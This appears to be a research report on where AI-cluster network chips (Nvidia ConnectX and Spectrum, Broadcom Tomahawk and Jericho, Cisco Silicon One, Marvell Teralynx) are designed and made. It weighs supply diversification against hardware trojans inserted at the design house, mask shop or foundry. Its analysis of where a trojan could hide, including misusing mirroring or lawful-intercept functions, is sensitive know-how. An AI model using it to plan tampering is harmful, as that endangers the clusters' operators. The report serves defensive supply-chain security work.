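When Nvidia introduced its 800-gigabit switches in 2024, it initially paired the InfiniBand platform with ConnectX-8 and the Ethernet platform with the BlueField-3 SuperNIC, according to DatacenterDynamics. BlueField-3 wasn't limited to Ethernet, since Nvidia had sold it for InfiniBand with Quantum-2 three years earlier.

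Nvidia's newest generation also shares chips between InfiniBand and Ethernet. Nvidia lists ConnectX-9 as part of its Quantum-X800 InfiniBand platform and also pairs it with Spectrum-6 for Ethernet. BlueField-4 can run either Ethernet or InfiniBand at 800 gigabits per second, according to Lockwood's notes, which draw on Nvidia's datasheet.

In a two-layer network, each NIC uses three switch ports' worth of its own bandwidth, so a switch chip with bandwidth *B* can support *B*/(3*b*) NICs of bandwidth *b*. For 800-gigabit NICs, that is 12 per Quantum-X800 chip and about 43 per Spectrum-6 chip.

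A cluster with 1,000 such NICs needs about 83 switch chips on InfiniBand and about 23 on Ethernet. A buyer who changes from one to the other replaces all the switch chips but uses the same NIC design. The NICs make up 92 percent of the network chips on InfiniBand and 98 percent on Ethernet. The newest systems have even more NICs per accelerator. ServeTheHome reports that a Rubin GPU gets 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, which would take two 800-gigabit ConnectX-9 chips.

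These shares count chips and don't measure how dangerous each one could be. But the NIC, which is the same in both kinds of cluster, also has the most direct access to model weights, so a security team would worry about it most. If someone altered the ConnectX-8 design or its masks, both InfiniBand and Ethernet clusters would contain the alteration. Changing protocol would help only if the trojan depended on circuits that one of the two protocols doesn't use.

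The same chip can still behave differently in InfiniBand and Ethernet networks. ConnectX-8 has 16 small programmable cores that run congestion-control algorithms, and Burstein's diagrams show a built-in Ethernet switch that spreads one NIC's traffic over up to eight ports. An InfiniBand cluster has no use for that switch. Two cards with identical chips can therefore have different firmware and settings, which a defender has to check separately from the hardware.

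BlueField-4 adds to this reliance on a single NIC design. According to Nvidia's datasheet, it combines a Grace processor with ConnectX-9 networking. At Hot Chips in August 2026, Nvidia demonstrated a BlueField-4 monitoring traffic on all the ConnectX-9 NICs in a Vera Rubin system. This gives the operator a way to notice a misbehaving NIC, but it would be less useful against a trojan in the ConnectX-9 design itself, since the DPU's own network connection could contain the same trojan.

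### How much the Quantum and Spectrum chips share

The clearest evidence that the InfiniBand and Ethernet switch chips share a heritage is their software. A Mellanox product brief describes one software development kit that controlled SwitchX-2, both generations of Switch-IB, and Spectrum. A later NVIDIA brief adds the first Quantum chip to the list. Programmers could use the same code library for both kinds of switch, which suggests that the chips presented similar controls to software. Their circuits may still have differed, because a software kit can hide large differences in hardware.

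The current chips also use SerDes of the same speed. In the photonic versions of both lines, each port has four lanes that each carry 224 gigabits per second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Commercializes Silicon Photonics with InfiniBand and Ethernet Switches* (2025). A company with one SerDes team would have little reason to design two circuits for the same job, so the two lines probably share some SerDes design. This is an inference, and the shared blocks would need separate physical layouts if the two chips use different processes.

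Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand and Spectrum-4 Ethernet switch chips are different dies. They came out within about a year of each other, but Quantum-2 is made on a 7-nanometer process and Spectrum-4 on a 4-nanometer process, so the same masks could not have produced both.

The difference is larger in the current generation. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Quantum-X800 as a single die that includes its SerDes. Nvidia builds a 144-port switch by connecting every port to four of these chips. Spectrum-6 is a package of at least nine dies. A large central die does the switching, and eight smaller chiplets around it hold the SerDes. Each chiplet has 64 lanes and 12.8 terabits per second of bandwidth.

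Patel and colleagues describe the photonic version of Spectrum-6. Nvidia's manual also covers models with ordinary pluggable optics and refers to the same ASIC, so those models probably contain the same chiplets. Tracing the supply chain may therefore require identifying two process nodes, since Nvidia could make the central die on one and the SerDes chiplets on another. Chip designers commonly separate them this way to avoid paying for the most advanced process where it brings little benefit.

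The Quantum chips contain the arithmetic units for SHARP, while Spectrum-4 can encrypt traffic on a quarter of its ports, up to 12.8 terabits per second, using the Ethernet security standard MACsec, according to Wheeler.

An insider who corrupted a block of code used by both the InfiniBand and Ethernet teams, such as part of the packet-processing logic, could place the same trojan in both lines of chips. Someone at the foundry or mask shop would have to attack each chip separately. A buyer who changes protocol but stays with Nvidia therefore gets different switch dies and some protection against tampering with one set of masks, but less protection against tampering at the design house.

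The InfiniBand and Ethernet lines also share some suppliers. NVIDIA's *A New Era in Data Center Networking* lists TSMC for the optical engines and SPIL for packaging and testing in the photonic versions of both lines.

### Does Samsung make any of Nvidia's network chips?

Nothing public links Samsung's foundry to an Nvidia switch chip, NIC or DPU. The clearest current reason for Nvidia to list Samsung among its foundries is an accelerator, the Groq 3 LPU. In March 2026, *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) reported that Samsung makes this chip on its SF4 process. Groq is a chip company whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion while hiring most of its staff, and its LPU is a processor for running trained AI models quickly. Samsung may also make other Nvidia products, but because it makes the LPU, its listing in the filing doesn't have to mean that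 it makes Nvidia's network chips.

The LPU has SerDes on its die, and the 256 LPUs in a rack connect directly to one another without a switch chip. Patel and colleagues calculate that these links total about 640 terabytes per second per rack. A cluster that uses LPX, Nvidia's rack for these chips, therefore sends data through circuits that Samsung made. To reach Nvidia's GPUs, the data leaves the LPUs through programmable chips from Altera, which take the place of a NIC, and then crosses ordinary Spectrum-X Ethernet switches.

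Patel and colleagues expect a small update of the chip to stay on Samsung's SF4 process and the generation after that, LP40, to move to TSMC's N3P.

For the undisclosed entries in the table, no public document rules out Samsung as the manufacturer of, for example, ConnectX-9 or one of the SerDes chiplets in Spectrum-6. But there is no positive evidence that Samsung makes them, and the history of the product line suggests it doesn't.

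### What Nvidia is shipping now

NVIDIA (2026) launched the Rubin platform with its four network chips on January 5, 2026. Globes reported at the time that the Rubin GPU was in production but wouldn't be on sale until the second half of the year. On March 16, NVIDIA (2026) announced that all the platform's chips, including Spectrum-6, ConnectX-9, BlueField-4 and the NVLink 6 switch, were in full production. The announcement was about manufacturing and doesn't mean that customers were using the chips.

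Deliveries of Spectrum-6 had begun by July. Nvidia described the switch as arriving in large AI data centers and named CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla among the first buyers. Most of the wording was about the future, but a Nebius executive explained why the company had "brought it in early", which suggests that at least one customer already had the hardware. The platform pairs Spectrum-6 with the ConnectX-9 NIC, so the NIC's rollout probably follows a similar schedule. The best evidence of BlueField-4's rollout is a live demonstration inside a Vera Rubin system in August. Nvidia hasn't published shipment numbers for any of these chips.

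Older generations remain in use alongside the newer chips, and Nvidia is still rolling some of them out. ConnectX-8 was shipping by August 2025, although ServeTheHome's testers had trouble getting one. Lockwood records that the cloud company Lambda put a photonic Quantum-X800 switch into production use in June 2026, with servers from the generation before Rubin. A cluster today may well contain chips from two generations, and probably from two process nodes.

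Nvidia uses the name "BlueField-4" for more than one product, so anyone tracing a BlueField-4 back to its factories needs to know which rack it came from. In the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, it consists of one Grace processor and one ConnectX-9. In Nvidia's STX storage racks, according to Patel and colleagues, it has a newer Vera processor and two ConnectX-9 chips.

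## Where are Broadcom's Tomahawk, Jericho and Thor chips designed and made?

Nvidia builds its network chips into its own switches. Broadcom leads the market for switch chips that any equipment maker can buy, according to The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*. A cluster can therefore run on Broadcom chips even if every switch in it carries another company's name.

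Three Broadcom chip families matter for AI clusters. Tomahawk chips are switch ASICs with very high bandwidth and small packet buffers. Jericho chips have deep buffers, which suit them to links between buildings and sites. Thor chips are NICs. Byrne explains in *Tomahawk 5 Switches At 51.2Tbps* that keeping the families separate lets Broadcom leave features out of Tomahawk and use the space for throughput.

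Long links require deep buffers. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through fiber. If a receiving chip runs short of buffer space and signals the sender to pause, the signal takes half a millisecond to arrive, and data already in the fiber keeps coming for another half millisecond. Jericho4, the newest chip in the family, can combine four 800-gigabit links into one port of 3.2 terabits per second (Broadcom, 2025), which can carry 400 megabytes in a millisecond. By comparison, the packet buffer of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 holds 256 megabytes for all its ports together. *Broadcom unveils Jericho4 at OCP Taipei* (Chen, 2025) reports that Jericho4 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies inside the chip's package.

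Jericho4 can also encrypt every port at full speed with MACsec. This protects data on the fiber between two sites from eavesdroppers, but not from a Jericho4 chip that has been altered, because the chip handles the data before encrypting it.

Some operators also use Jericho chips inside a single building. In a Tomahawk network, the NICs control how traffic is spread over the available paths. In a Jericho network, which Broadcom calls a scheduled fabric, the switches do this, so the NICs can be simpler. Operators who choose this design depend on two Broadcom switch chips instead of one, with Jericho as the leaf switches and its companion chip, Ramon, as the spine. Byrne calculates in *Broadcom Retargets Jericho at AI Clusters* that Jericho3-AI and Ramon3 chips can together provide 32,768 ports of 800 gigabits per second.

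### Who designs each family

Jericho comes from Dune Networks, an Israeli company founded in 2000. Broadcom agreed to buy it in late 2009 for about $178 million. Dune then had 100 employees in Yakum, north of Tel Aviv, and in Sunnyvale, California, according to Globes' *Broadcom buys Israeli start-up Dune Networks* (2009). Converge Digest reported at the time that Dune's chipset had one type of chip that processed packets at the edge of a large switch and another that connected the edge chips to each other. Jericho and Ramon divide the work the same way.

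Broadcom still uses the Dune name. It recently advertised a job at its "Dune R&D Center (StrataDNX product line)" on the campus of Tel Aviv University. StrataDNX is the product line that includes Jericho. Another Broadcom advertisement, *R&D Software Development*, mentions AI networks among the center's uses.

Both of these positions are for programmers, so they don't prove that the center designs circuits. An older advertisement, Granot (2015), in *[JOB] Broadcom (ex Dune Networks) is hiring*, sought engineers in Yakum for architecture, logic design, test circuitry and physical layout, and offered work at a new site in Nazareth. Those jobs cover nearly every step before the design goes to the foundry. Broadcom's advertisements confirm that the Dune center works on the Jericho line, but we can only infer that Israeli engineers led the design of Jericho4. If they did, a buyer who replaces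 Nvidia's newest switches with Jericho4 would still be using chips designed mainly in Israel.

The design sites of Tomahawk and Thor are much less clear. Broadcom issues its Tomahawk announcements from its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, but that is weak evidence of where the engineers work. Its annual report doesn't list which chips are designed at which sites. This is too little evidence to infer a country of design for either chip.

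### Foundries and nodes

Broadcom usually discloses the node of a new network chip and less often the foundry.

| Chip | Type | Dies in the package | Foundry | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 4 | Switch, 25.6 Tb/s | One | TSMC (reported) | 7 nm (reported) |
| Tomahawk 5 | Switch, 51.2 Tb/s | One | TSMC (confirmed) | N5 (confirmed) |
| Tomahawk 6 | Switch, 102.4 Tb/s | Core die and SerDes chiplets | TSMC (reported) | 3 nm (confirmed) |
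| Tomahawk Ultra | Scale-up switch | Unclear | TSMC (confirmed) | 5 nm (confirmed) |
| Jericho3-AI | Deep-buffer switch | Unclear | TSMC (inferred) | 5 nm (inferred) |
| Jericho4 | Deep-buffer router | Several | TSMC (inferred) | 3 nm (confirmed) |
| Thor 2 | NIC, 400 Gb/s | Unclear | TSMC (inferred) | 5 nm (confirmed) |
| Thor Ultra | NIC, 800 Gb/s | One (inferred) | TSMC (inferred) | 5 nm (confirmed) |

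The evidence is best for Tomahawk 5, because TechInsights examined the die, and for Tomahawk Ultra. According to Broadcom senior vice president Ram Velaga, TSMC makes Tomahawk Ultra on its 5-nanometer process (Cherney, 2025, *Broadcom launches new Tomahawk Ultra networking chip in AI battle against Nvidia*, Reuters). Broadcom's engineers spent about three years designing the chip, originally for supercomputers, and adapted it when demand for AI grew. It competes with Nvidia's NVLink switch in scale-up networks.

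Broadcom's own presentation gave Tomahawk 6's node as 3 nanometers. The Next Platform took this to mean TSMC's N3, though Samsung also sells a 3-nanometer process. Cherney, who also interviewed Velaga about this chip, names TSMC as the manufacturer but doesn't attribute that statement to him. TrendForce's *Broadcom's New Networking Chip for AI Reportedly Built on TSMC's 3nm* (2025) cites the Reuters report, so it adds no independent evidence. Strictly speaking, the foundry is only "reported", but there is little doubt that it is TSMC, which supplies about 95 percent of Broadcom's outsourced wafers.

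Jericho4 is made on the same process node as Tomahawk 6, and its SerDes run at the same speed, 200 gigabits per second per lane. This suggests that the two chips come from the same foundry and share some SerDes design. If they do share SerDes design, an insider on the SerDes team could affect both families.

The 5-nanometer entry for Jericho3-AI is inferred from its SerDes speed and release date. Its SerDes lanes run at about 100 gigabits per second, like those of Tomahawk 5, and Broadcom released it after Tomahawk 5 and before its 3-nanometer chips.

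### Why Broadcom split Tomahawk 6 into several dies

Tomahawk 4 is a single die with more than 31 billion transistors, including 512 SerDes at 50 gigabits per second and four small Arm processors that run the switch's firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*. Tomahawk 5 is also a single die and has 512 SerDes at twice the speed. The Next Platform reports that Broadcom avoided chiplets for as long as it could because signals take extra time and power to cross between dies.

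Larger dies have a lower yield, which is the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, a die of area *A* is free of defects with probability e^(−*AD*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of wafer area. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, 45 percent of 8-square-centimeter dies work, compared with 82 percent of 2-square-centimeter dies. A designer who splits the chip into smaller dies can test them separately and throw away only the bad ones.

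Broadcom probably also had to move to chiplets because of size. Velaga told Cherney that the move roughly doubled the silicon area. The machines that print circuits on wafers can expose only about 8.6 square centimeters at once, which limits the size of a single die. A die with twice the silicon of Tomahawk 5 would probably have exceeded that limit.

In Tomahawk 6, a core die processes the packets and manages the traffic, and chiplets around it hold the SerDes. Broadcom sells two versions. One has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, on four chiplets of 128 lanes each, and the other has 1,024 lanes of 100 gigabits. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the Tomahawk line, told Gazettabyte, a trade publication on optical communications, that both versions use the same core die with different chiplets.

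This works because both versions carry 102,400 gigabits per second, either over 512 lanes at 200 gigabits per second each or over 1,024 lanes at 100. The chiplets convert signals from these outside lanes into data for short links to the core, so the core's circuits don't have to match the lanes' speed. If Broadcom had put everything on one die, it would have needed two complete chip designs. Del Vecchio said demand was too strong to accept a delay between the two versions.

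Broadcom told The Next Platform that all the parts of Tomahawk 6, including the SerDes chiplets, are 3-nanometer. That makes the chip easier to trace than Nvidia's Spectrum-6, whose dies may come from two processes. The Next Platform had expected the SerDes chiplets to use an older node than the core, because input and output circuits shrink much less than logic does at finer nodes.

There are still at least three sets of masks to protect, one for the core and one for each kind of chiplet. Altering the core's masks would affect every Tomahawk 6. The core also reads addresses and chooses routes, so a trojan there could misdirect traffic selectively. An altered SerDes chiplet would affect only one version and would have access to less information about the packets, but it could still corrupt or drop data passing through it.

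Faster chips also reduce the number of chips a network needs. Tomahawk 6 has 512 ports at 200 gigabits, so connecting 131,072 accelerators with one 200-gigabit link each takes 512 leaf switches and 256 spine switches, or 768 chips. A 51.2-terabit chip has only 256 such ports, so the same network needs a third layer, with 1,024 chips in each of the lower two layers and 512 at the top. The total is 2,560 chips, 3.3 times as many, which agrees with the ratio in The Next Platform's article. To give each accelerator 800 gigabits, the operator builds four of these networks in parallel, using 3,072 Tomahawk 6 chips. An inspector would have fewer chips to check, but a single altered chip would handle more of the traffic.

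### Rollout and successor

Broadcom began shipping samples of Tomahawk 6 in June 2025 and announced production volumes on March 12, 2026, according to Broadcom (2026). By September, nearly all the large cloud and AI companies that design accelerators with Broadcom were using the chip, as were some that don't, according to Charlie Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's chip business, quoted in Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). He said customers had deployed both versions. On the same call, a J.P. Morgan analyst mentioned hearing that Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for the following year.

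Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in March 2026 that the next chip in the line, Tomahawk 7, would double performance and extend the company's lead in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026). The doubling fits The Next Platform's figure of 204.8 terabits per second. Neither article gives a process node or a foundry. Tan also said Broadcom had secured its supply of leading-edge wafers through 2028, which makes a change of foundry before then unlikely.

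### Thor

Thor Ultra can read and write GPU memory directly, as Nvidia's NICs can. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Thor Ultra Ethernet NIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers a talk in which Broadcom described the chip as a 5-nanometer design with 2.4 billion transistors in a 27 by 27 millimeter package. The previous chip, Thor 2, runs at half the speed and also uses a 5-nanometer process, according to Gazettabyte's *Broadcom's Thor 2 looks to hammer top spot in AI NICs*.

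Thor Ultra has 2.4 billion transistors, about one-thirteenth as many as Tomahawk 4 and about one-fiftieth as many as Nvidia's BlueField-4 DPU. This gives a laboratory less to photograph and compare, so Thor Ultra should be one of the easier network chips to inspect, though it still has far too many transistors to check by eye.

Thor Ultra's firmware check relies on values stored in fuses, which are tiny links that a factory sets permanently. The company that tests the chip may also set the fuses, but Broadcom doesn't identify that company.

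A buyer can choose the NIC separately from the switch. Thor connects to other vendors' Ethernet switches, and Tomahawk 6 works with any Ethernet NIC, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025). A cluster with Tomahawk switches may therefore have Nvidia's ConnectX NICs in its servers.

### One chip in many brands of switch

It is often hard to tell from a switch's brand which chip is inside. Sean (2026), in *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*, lists Arista, Celestica and Cisco among the makers of switches for AI clusters and calls the switch chip the bottleneck. Cisco has its own chips, but Arista and Celestica both use Broadcom's.

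Arista's 7060XE7 switches contain Tomahawk 6, according to *СЖО и 1,6 Тбит/с на порт* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. ServerNews also reported that Micas Networks announced switches containing the chip in October 2026. Telecompaper's *DriveNets prepares Q3 release of Tomahawk 6-powered rack systems* describes two rack systems that use it. Broadcom's announcement of Jericho4 includes endorsements from Arista, Nokia, Accton, UfiSpace, Micas, DriveNets and Nexthop, most of which already sold systems built around that chip or planned to build them.

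Suppose an operator buys half its switches from Arista and half from Micas, to avoid relying on one supplier. The two halves have different circuit boards and probably different operating systems and board factories. If someone adds a component to one company's boards or corrupts its firmware, the other half of the network is unaffected. But both halves contain Tomahawk 6, so they share a design team, a foundry and a set of core masks.

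The operator would get more varied chips by mixing chip families from a single brand. Arista's R-Series uses Jericho chips, so an R-Series router and a 7060XE7 switch contain different dies, probably designed by different teams, although TSMC very likely makes both. Jericho can't replace Tomahawk everywhere at the same cost, so few operators would mix the two for security alone.

A switch's advertised capacity doesn't reliably identify its chip. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's Spectrum-6 are both 102.4-terabit chips. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* describes three different Tomahawk 6 switches seen before the chip's launch, all labeled only as 102.4-terabit models. Buyers can identify the chip by asking for its part number, which is BCM78910 for the 100-gigabit version of Tomahawk 6.

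Because Tomahawk 6 is widely used, an attacker could reach most of the largest AI companies with one change to the chip's core masks. But the attacker would have little control over which clusters received the altered chips, and each additional customer would be another chance for someone to notice unusual behavior.

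## Who makes the alternatives from Cisco, Marvell, AMD and Intel?

A buyer who wants to avoid both Nvidia and Broadcom usually has to combine suppliers. Cisco and Marvell sell switch ASICs with bandwidth similar to Broadcom's, while AMD and Intel sell NICs and DPUs. Astera Labs, a newer company, sells switch chips for scale-up networks.

| Chip | Type | Foundry | Node | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
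| Cisco G200 | Switch, 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC (inferred) | 5 nm (inferred) | In Cisco switches since 2024 |
| Cisco P200 | Deep-buffer router, 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Undisclosed | Shipping since 2025 |
| Cisco G300 | Switch, 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC (reported) | 3 nm (reported) | Shipping since 2026 |
| Marvell Teralynx 10 | Switch, 51.2 Tb/s | TSMC (reported) | 5 nm (reported) | In volume since 2024 |
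| Marvell Teralynx T100 | Switch, 102.4 Tb/s | TSMC (confirmed plan) | 3 nm (confirmed plan) | Samples due in July 2026 |
| AMD Pollara 400 | NIC, 400 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | Not established | Shipping since 2025 |
| AMD Vulcano | NIC, 800 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | 3 nm (reported) | Planned for 2026 |
| AMD Salina 400 | DPU, 400 Gb/s | TSMC (inferred) | 5 nm (reported) | Announced in 2024 |
| Intel Mount Evans | DPU, 200 Gb/s | TSMC (reported) | 7 nm (reported) | In use since 2022 |
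| Intel Mount Morgan | DPU, 400 Gb/s | TSMC (reported) | 5 nm (reported) | Presented in 2025 |
| Astera Scorpio | Scale-up switch | TSMC (inferred) | Not established | On sale |

The AMD and Intel entries come from general coverage of those companies' launches up to 2025, not from a cited document, so a buyer should check them with the vendor before relying on them.

### Cisco Silicon One

Cisco designs the Silicon One chips but does not own a factory to make them. In 2016 it bought Leaba Semiconductor, an Israeli start-up, and added its engineers to a larger Cisco team that had been planning a new chip family since 2015. Cisco spent more than $1 billion on the project before it released the first chip in 2019, according to Cisco's *The story of Silicon One* (2025).

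Leaba, based in Caesarea, Israel, was two years old and had announced no products when Cisco agreed to buy it. Globes' *Cisco buys Leaba Semiconductor for $350-400m* gives a higher price than Converge Digest's *Cisco to acquire Leaba Semiconductor*, which reports $320 million plus staff retention payments. Those payments may explain the difference.

Leaba's founders, Eyal Dagan and Ofer Iny, previously founded Dune Networks, the company behind Broadcom's Jericho chips. Cisco's staff profile *Ofer Iny* credits him with leading the architecture of Silicon One and, before that, with the architecture and product definition of Jericho. The two chip families probably don't share circuits, because Broadcom owned Dune's designs and Leaba had to start again.

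This common history limits how much variety a buyer can get. Israeli teams reportedly developed Nvidia's newest switch chips and probably led the work on Broadcom's Jericho4. *A Silicon Chip Developed in Israel Powers Cisco's New Router Series* (Kabir, 2019) reported that Cisco's center in Caesarea developed the first Silicon One chips. A buyer who uses all three companies gets chips from three separate design organizations, but the chips may all have been designed in one country.

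Cisco's job advertisements indicate that much of its chip design work happens in Caesarea. *Physical Design Team Leader* describes a team there responsible for every step from RTL, the readable hardware code, to GDS, the file format for the layout that goes to the foundry. *IC Package Engineer* places package design in the same town.

The Caesarea site therefore holds the layout, the package drawings and at least the code that the layout team needs. This helps security because Cisco doesn't have to give the design to an outside layout firm. But an attacker who got into the site could reach several stages of the design at once. The advertisements don't name individual chips, so the Israeli origin of the newest one, the G300, is inferred.

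#### G200 and P200

The G200, introduced in 2023, is a 51.2-terabit-per-second switch ASIC for connections within a building. The table's 5-nanometer entry is an inference from the two rival chips with the same bandwidth, Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 and Marvell's Teralynx 10, which came out at about the same time and use 5-nanometer TSMC processes.

The same inference doesn't work for the P200. It has the same bandwidth as the G200, but Cisco introduced it two years later, when 3-nanometer processes were available. Cisco (2025) gives neither a foundry nor a process node in the chip's data sheet.

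Like Broadcom's Jericho4, the P200 connects buildings and sites. It has a packet buffer on the die and a larger one elsewhere in the package. The block diagram from Cisco (2025) labels the larger buffer as HBM, so the package also contains dies from a memory manufacturer. The chip can encrypt its links at full speed, including with MACsec. As with Jericho4, this encryption doesn't cover data inside the package, so tampering with the memory dies could expose packets waiting in the buffer.

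Cisco advertises that networks of P200 chips can grow to more than 3 exabits per second. The chip has 512 ports of 100 gigabits per second, and a three-layer network of switches with *k* ports can have up to *k*³/4 outside connections. For 512 ports that is about 33.6 million connections, or 3.36 exabits per second, which is probably how Cisco arrived at the figure. This is a mathematical limit, and anyone is unlikely to build a network that large because it would take 5*k*²/4 chips, or 327,680.

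Cisco (2025) announced in October that routers containing the P200 chip were already shipping to a first group of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers.

#### G300

The G300 matches the bandwidth of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 and Nvidia's Spectrum-6. It has 512 SerDes that each carry 200 gigabits of data per second, according to Cisco's data sheet (2026), and an operator can group them into 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second.

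The technology site Techzine reports that TSMC makes the G300 on a 3-nanometer process. Its article draws on an interview with Martin Lund, who runs Cisco's hardware group, but doesn't attribute this detail to him. Cisco names no foundry in its announcement or data sheet, so the foundry and node are "reported". The article wrongly says that the G300 requires liquid cooling, when Cisco also sells air-cooled systems with the chip. The claim about TSMC is still very likely right, because only TSMC and Samsung sold 3-nanometer production to many outside customers while Cisco was designing the chip, and TSMC makes every comparable switch ASIC with a known foundry.

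Lund told Techzine that manufacturers can't currently build chips much larger than the G300. He was probably referring to the 8.6-square-centimeter exposure limit. If so, the G300, unlike Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum-6, is a single die close to that limit, and an investigator would have one die and one set of masks to trace.

Cisco says one G300 system provides the bandwidth of six systems from the previous generation. The G300 provides 102.4 terabits with one chip. Doing the same with 51.2-terabit switches takes a two-layer network, with four switches in the lower layer, because each uses half its bandwidth for outside connections, and two in the upper layer to join them.

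Operators can also reprogram the G300 after installing it. Its packet-processing circuits run programs in P4, a language for describing how network equipment handles packets. Someone who altered the chip at the foundry couldn't know which program it would later run, so a trojan triggered by a particular packet format might fail. But an attacker who broke into the update process could change how the switch behaves without altering the chip. Cisco makes corrupted updates harder to install by giving the chip a root of trust, a type of protected circuit that normally verifies software at start-up.

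Some of the G300's ordinary functions could also make a trojan simpler. Cisco lists among its features traffic mirroring, which sends a copy of selected packets to another port, and lawful intercept, which copies traffic for authorities with a legal order. A trojan built to steal data could turn on one of these functions with very few transistors, so it would not need its own copying circuits. Mirroring is common in switch chips, so competitors' chips have the same weakness.

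#### Did the G300 ship on time?

Cisco (2026) announced the G300 on February 10 and said that the chip and the systems built around it would ship that year. On October 12, Narcisi (2026) reported in *OCP 2026* that the first G300 systems were shipping to customers.

It is less clear how many Cisco has delivered. *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the same event and reported that the G300 chip was shipping "at volume". Both accounts may be accurate, because Cisco also sells Silicon One chips to companies that build their own switches, and it could have shipped many of those chips before its own systems. Neither article gives a number.

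Cisco expects $9 billion of AI infrastructure revenue from hyperscalers in the fiscal year that began in mid-2026, more than double the previous year's total (Narcisi, 2026, *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges*). Lund said five of the six major hyperscalers had adopted Silicon One. Neither figure is specific to the G300.

At the October event, Cisco also introduced the G302, a 51.2-terabit chip with 200-gigabit SerDes for front-end networks, and planned to start shipping it before the end of 2026. Cisco says the G302 brings the G300's functions into a smaller form. That could mean a separate, smaller die or a G300 with half its lanes turned off. If it is a G300 with half its lanes off, both products would come from the same masks, and a single alteration to those masks would affect both.

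Not all Cisco switches use the company's Silicon One chips. Narcisi reports that the Nexus 9100 switches use Nvidia's Spectrum chips. Cisco's Nexus Smart Switches combine its E100 switch chip with DPUs from AMD. An operator who buys Cisco switches to avoid Nvidia would have to check each model.

### Marvell Teralynx

Marvell's switch chips come from Innovium, a start-up founded in California in 2015 that Marvell bought in 2021. Marvell has engineering sites in many countries, so Innovium's origin is at best weak evidence of where Marvell designs the newest Teralynx chips.

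Marvell's established product, Teralynx 10, forwards 51.2 terabits per second. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) reports that TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometer process and that Marvell increased production in 2024. By 2025, Marvell had sold more than 20 million 400-gigabit ports across all Teralynx generations.

Morgan's estimate that these ports correspond to about 1.25 million switches is probably too high. Morgan lists the mass-produced chips at 12.8 to 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 32 to 128 such ports each, so twenty million ports would need between 156,000 and 625,000 chips. Even 156,000 chips would make Teralynx an established alternative to Broadcom, although many of these switches may be in ordinary cloud networks rather than AI clusters.

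Its successor, Teralynx T100, has twice the bandwidth. Morgan gives the total as 100.4 terabits per second, which looks like a slip, because the 512 lanes of 200 gigabits that Morgan also describes add up to 102.4. Rishi Chugh, who runs Marvell's switch business, told Morgan that the T100 is a single die, as large as the lithography machines can print, made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Morgan guesses the exact version is N3E. Marvell hadn't begun shipping samples at the time, so Chugh was describing a plan.

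Marvell built the T100 as a single die to save power. Chugh said the chip uses 25 percent less power than it would if the SerDes were on separate chiplets. Broadcom used separate SerDes chiplets in Tomahawk 6.

A die that large will often contain a defect, and Marvell appears to deal with this by including spare SerDes. Switch-chip vendors rarely release die photographs, but Morgan had one of this die and counted 76 SerDes blocks around its edge. Morgan's total of 608 lanes requires eight lanes per block, though the article gives the number as four. If 608 is right, the die has 96 more lanes than the 512 that customers can use.

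The simple yield formula for Tomahawk shows how spare lanes help. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, 42 percent of 8.6-square-centimeter dies have no defects. If the SerDes took up a third of the die and the spares could make up for any defect there, only defects in the other two-thirds would ruin a chip, and the yield would rise to 56 percent. The real defect rate and area are not public, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

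Spare lanes would also make inspection a little harder. Two untampered T100 chips could have different lanes switched off, so they might draw power in slightly different patterns. An inspector comparing chips electrically would have to separate those normal differences from signs of tampering. The photograph shows outsiders the rough layout of the die, including the memory and four packet-processing blocks, but in far too little detail to find a small trojan.

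Morgan wrote on July 17, 2026 that T100 samples would go out "any day now". Broadcom took about nine months to go from Tomahawk 6 samples to volume production. If Marvell takes as long, the T100 will reach volume production around April 2027, so it is unlikely to be in large clusters yet.

Chris Koopmans, Marvell's president and chief operating officer, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the company had begun talks with TSMC about using A14, a 1.4-nanometer process, in its next generation of products, according to TechNews' *邁威爾洽台積 A14 製程 COO：高速傳輸是 AI 關鍵* (2026). Marvell's annual report also lists A14 among the processes the company is developing chips for. Koopmans didn't say whether the products would include switches, so a Teralynx chip on A14 is only a possibility.

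Marvell says further gains in switch performance depend on faster SerDes and better packaging (Liu, 2026, *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development*). It would have to redo those SerDes for a new foundry, which makes a change of foundry less likely.

### AMD Pensando

AMD entered this market in 2022, when it bought Pensando Systems for about $1.9 billion. Former Cisco engineers had founded Pensando in California in 2017 to build programmable DPUs. Pensando's chips run P4 programs, as Cisco's G300 does. AMD's network chips therefore originated in California, but AMD also has engineers in India and elsewhere, and how it divides the work on any particular chip isn't clear.

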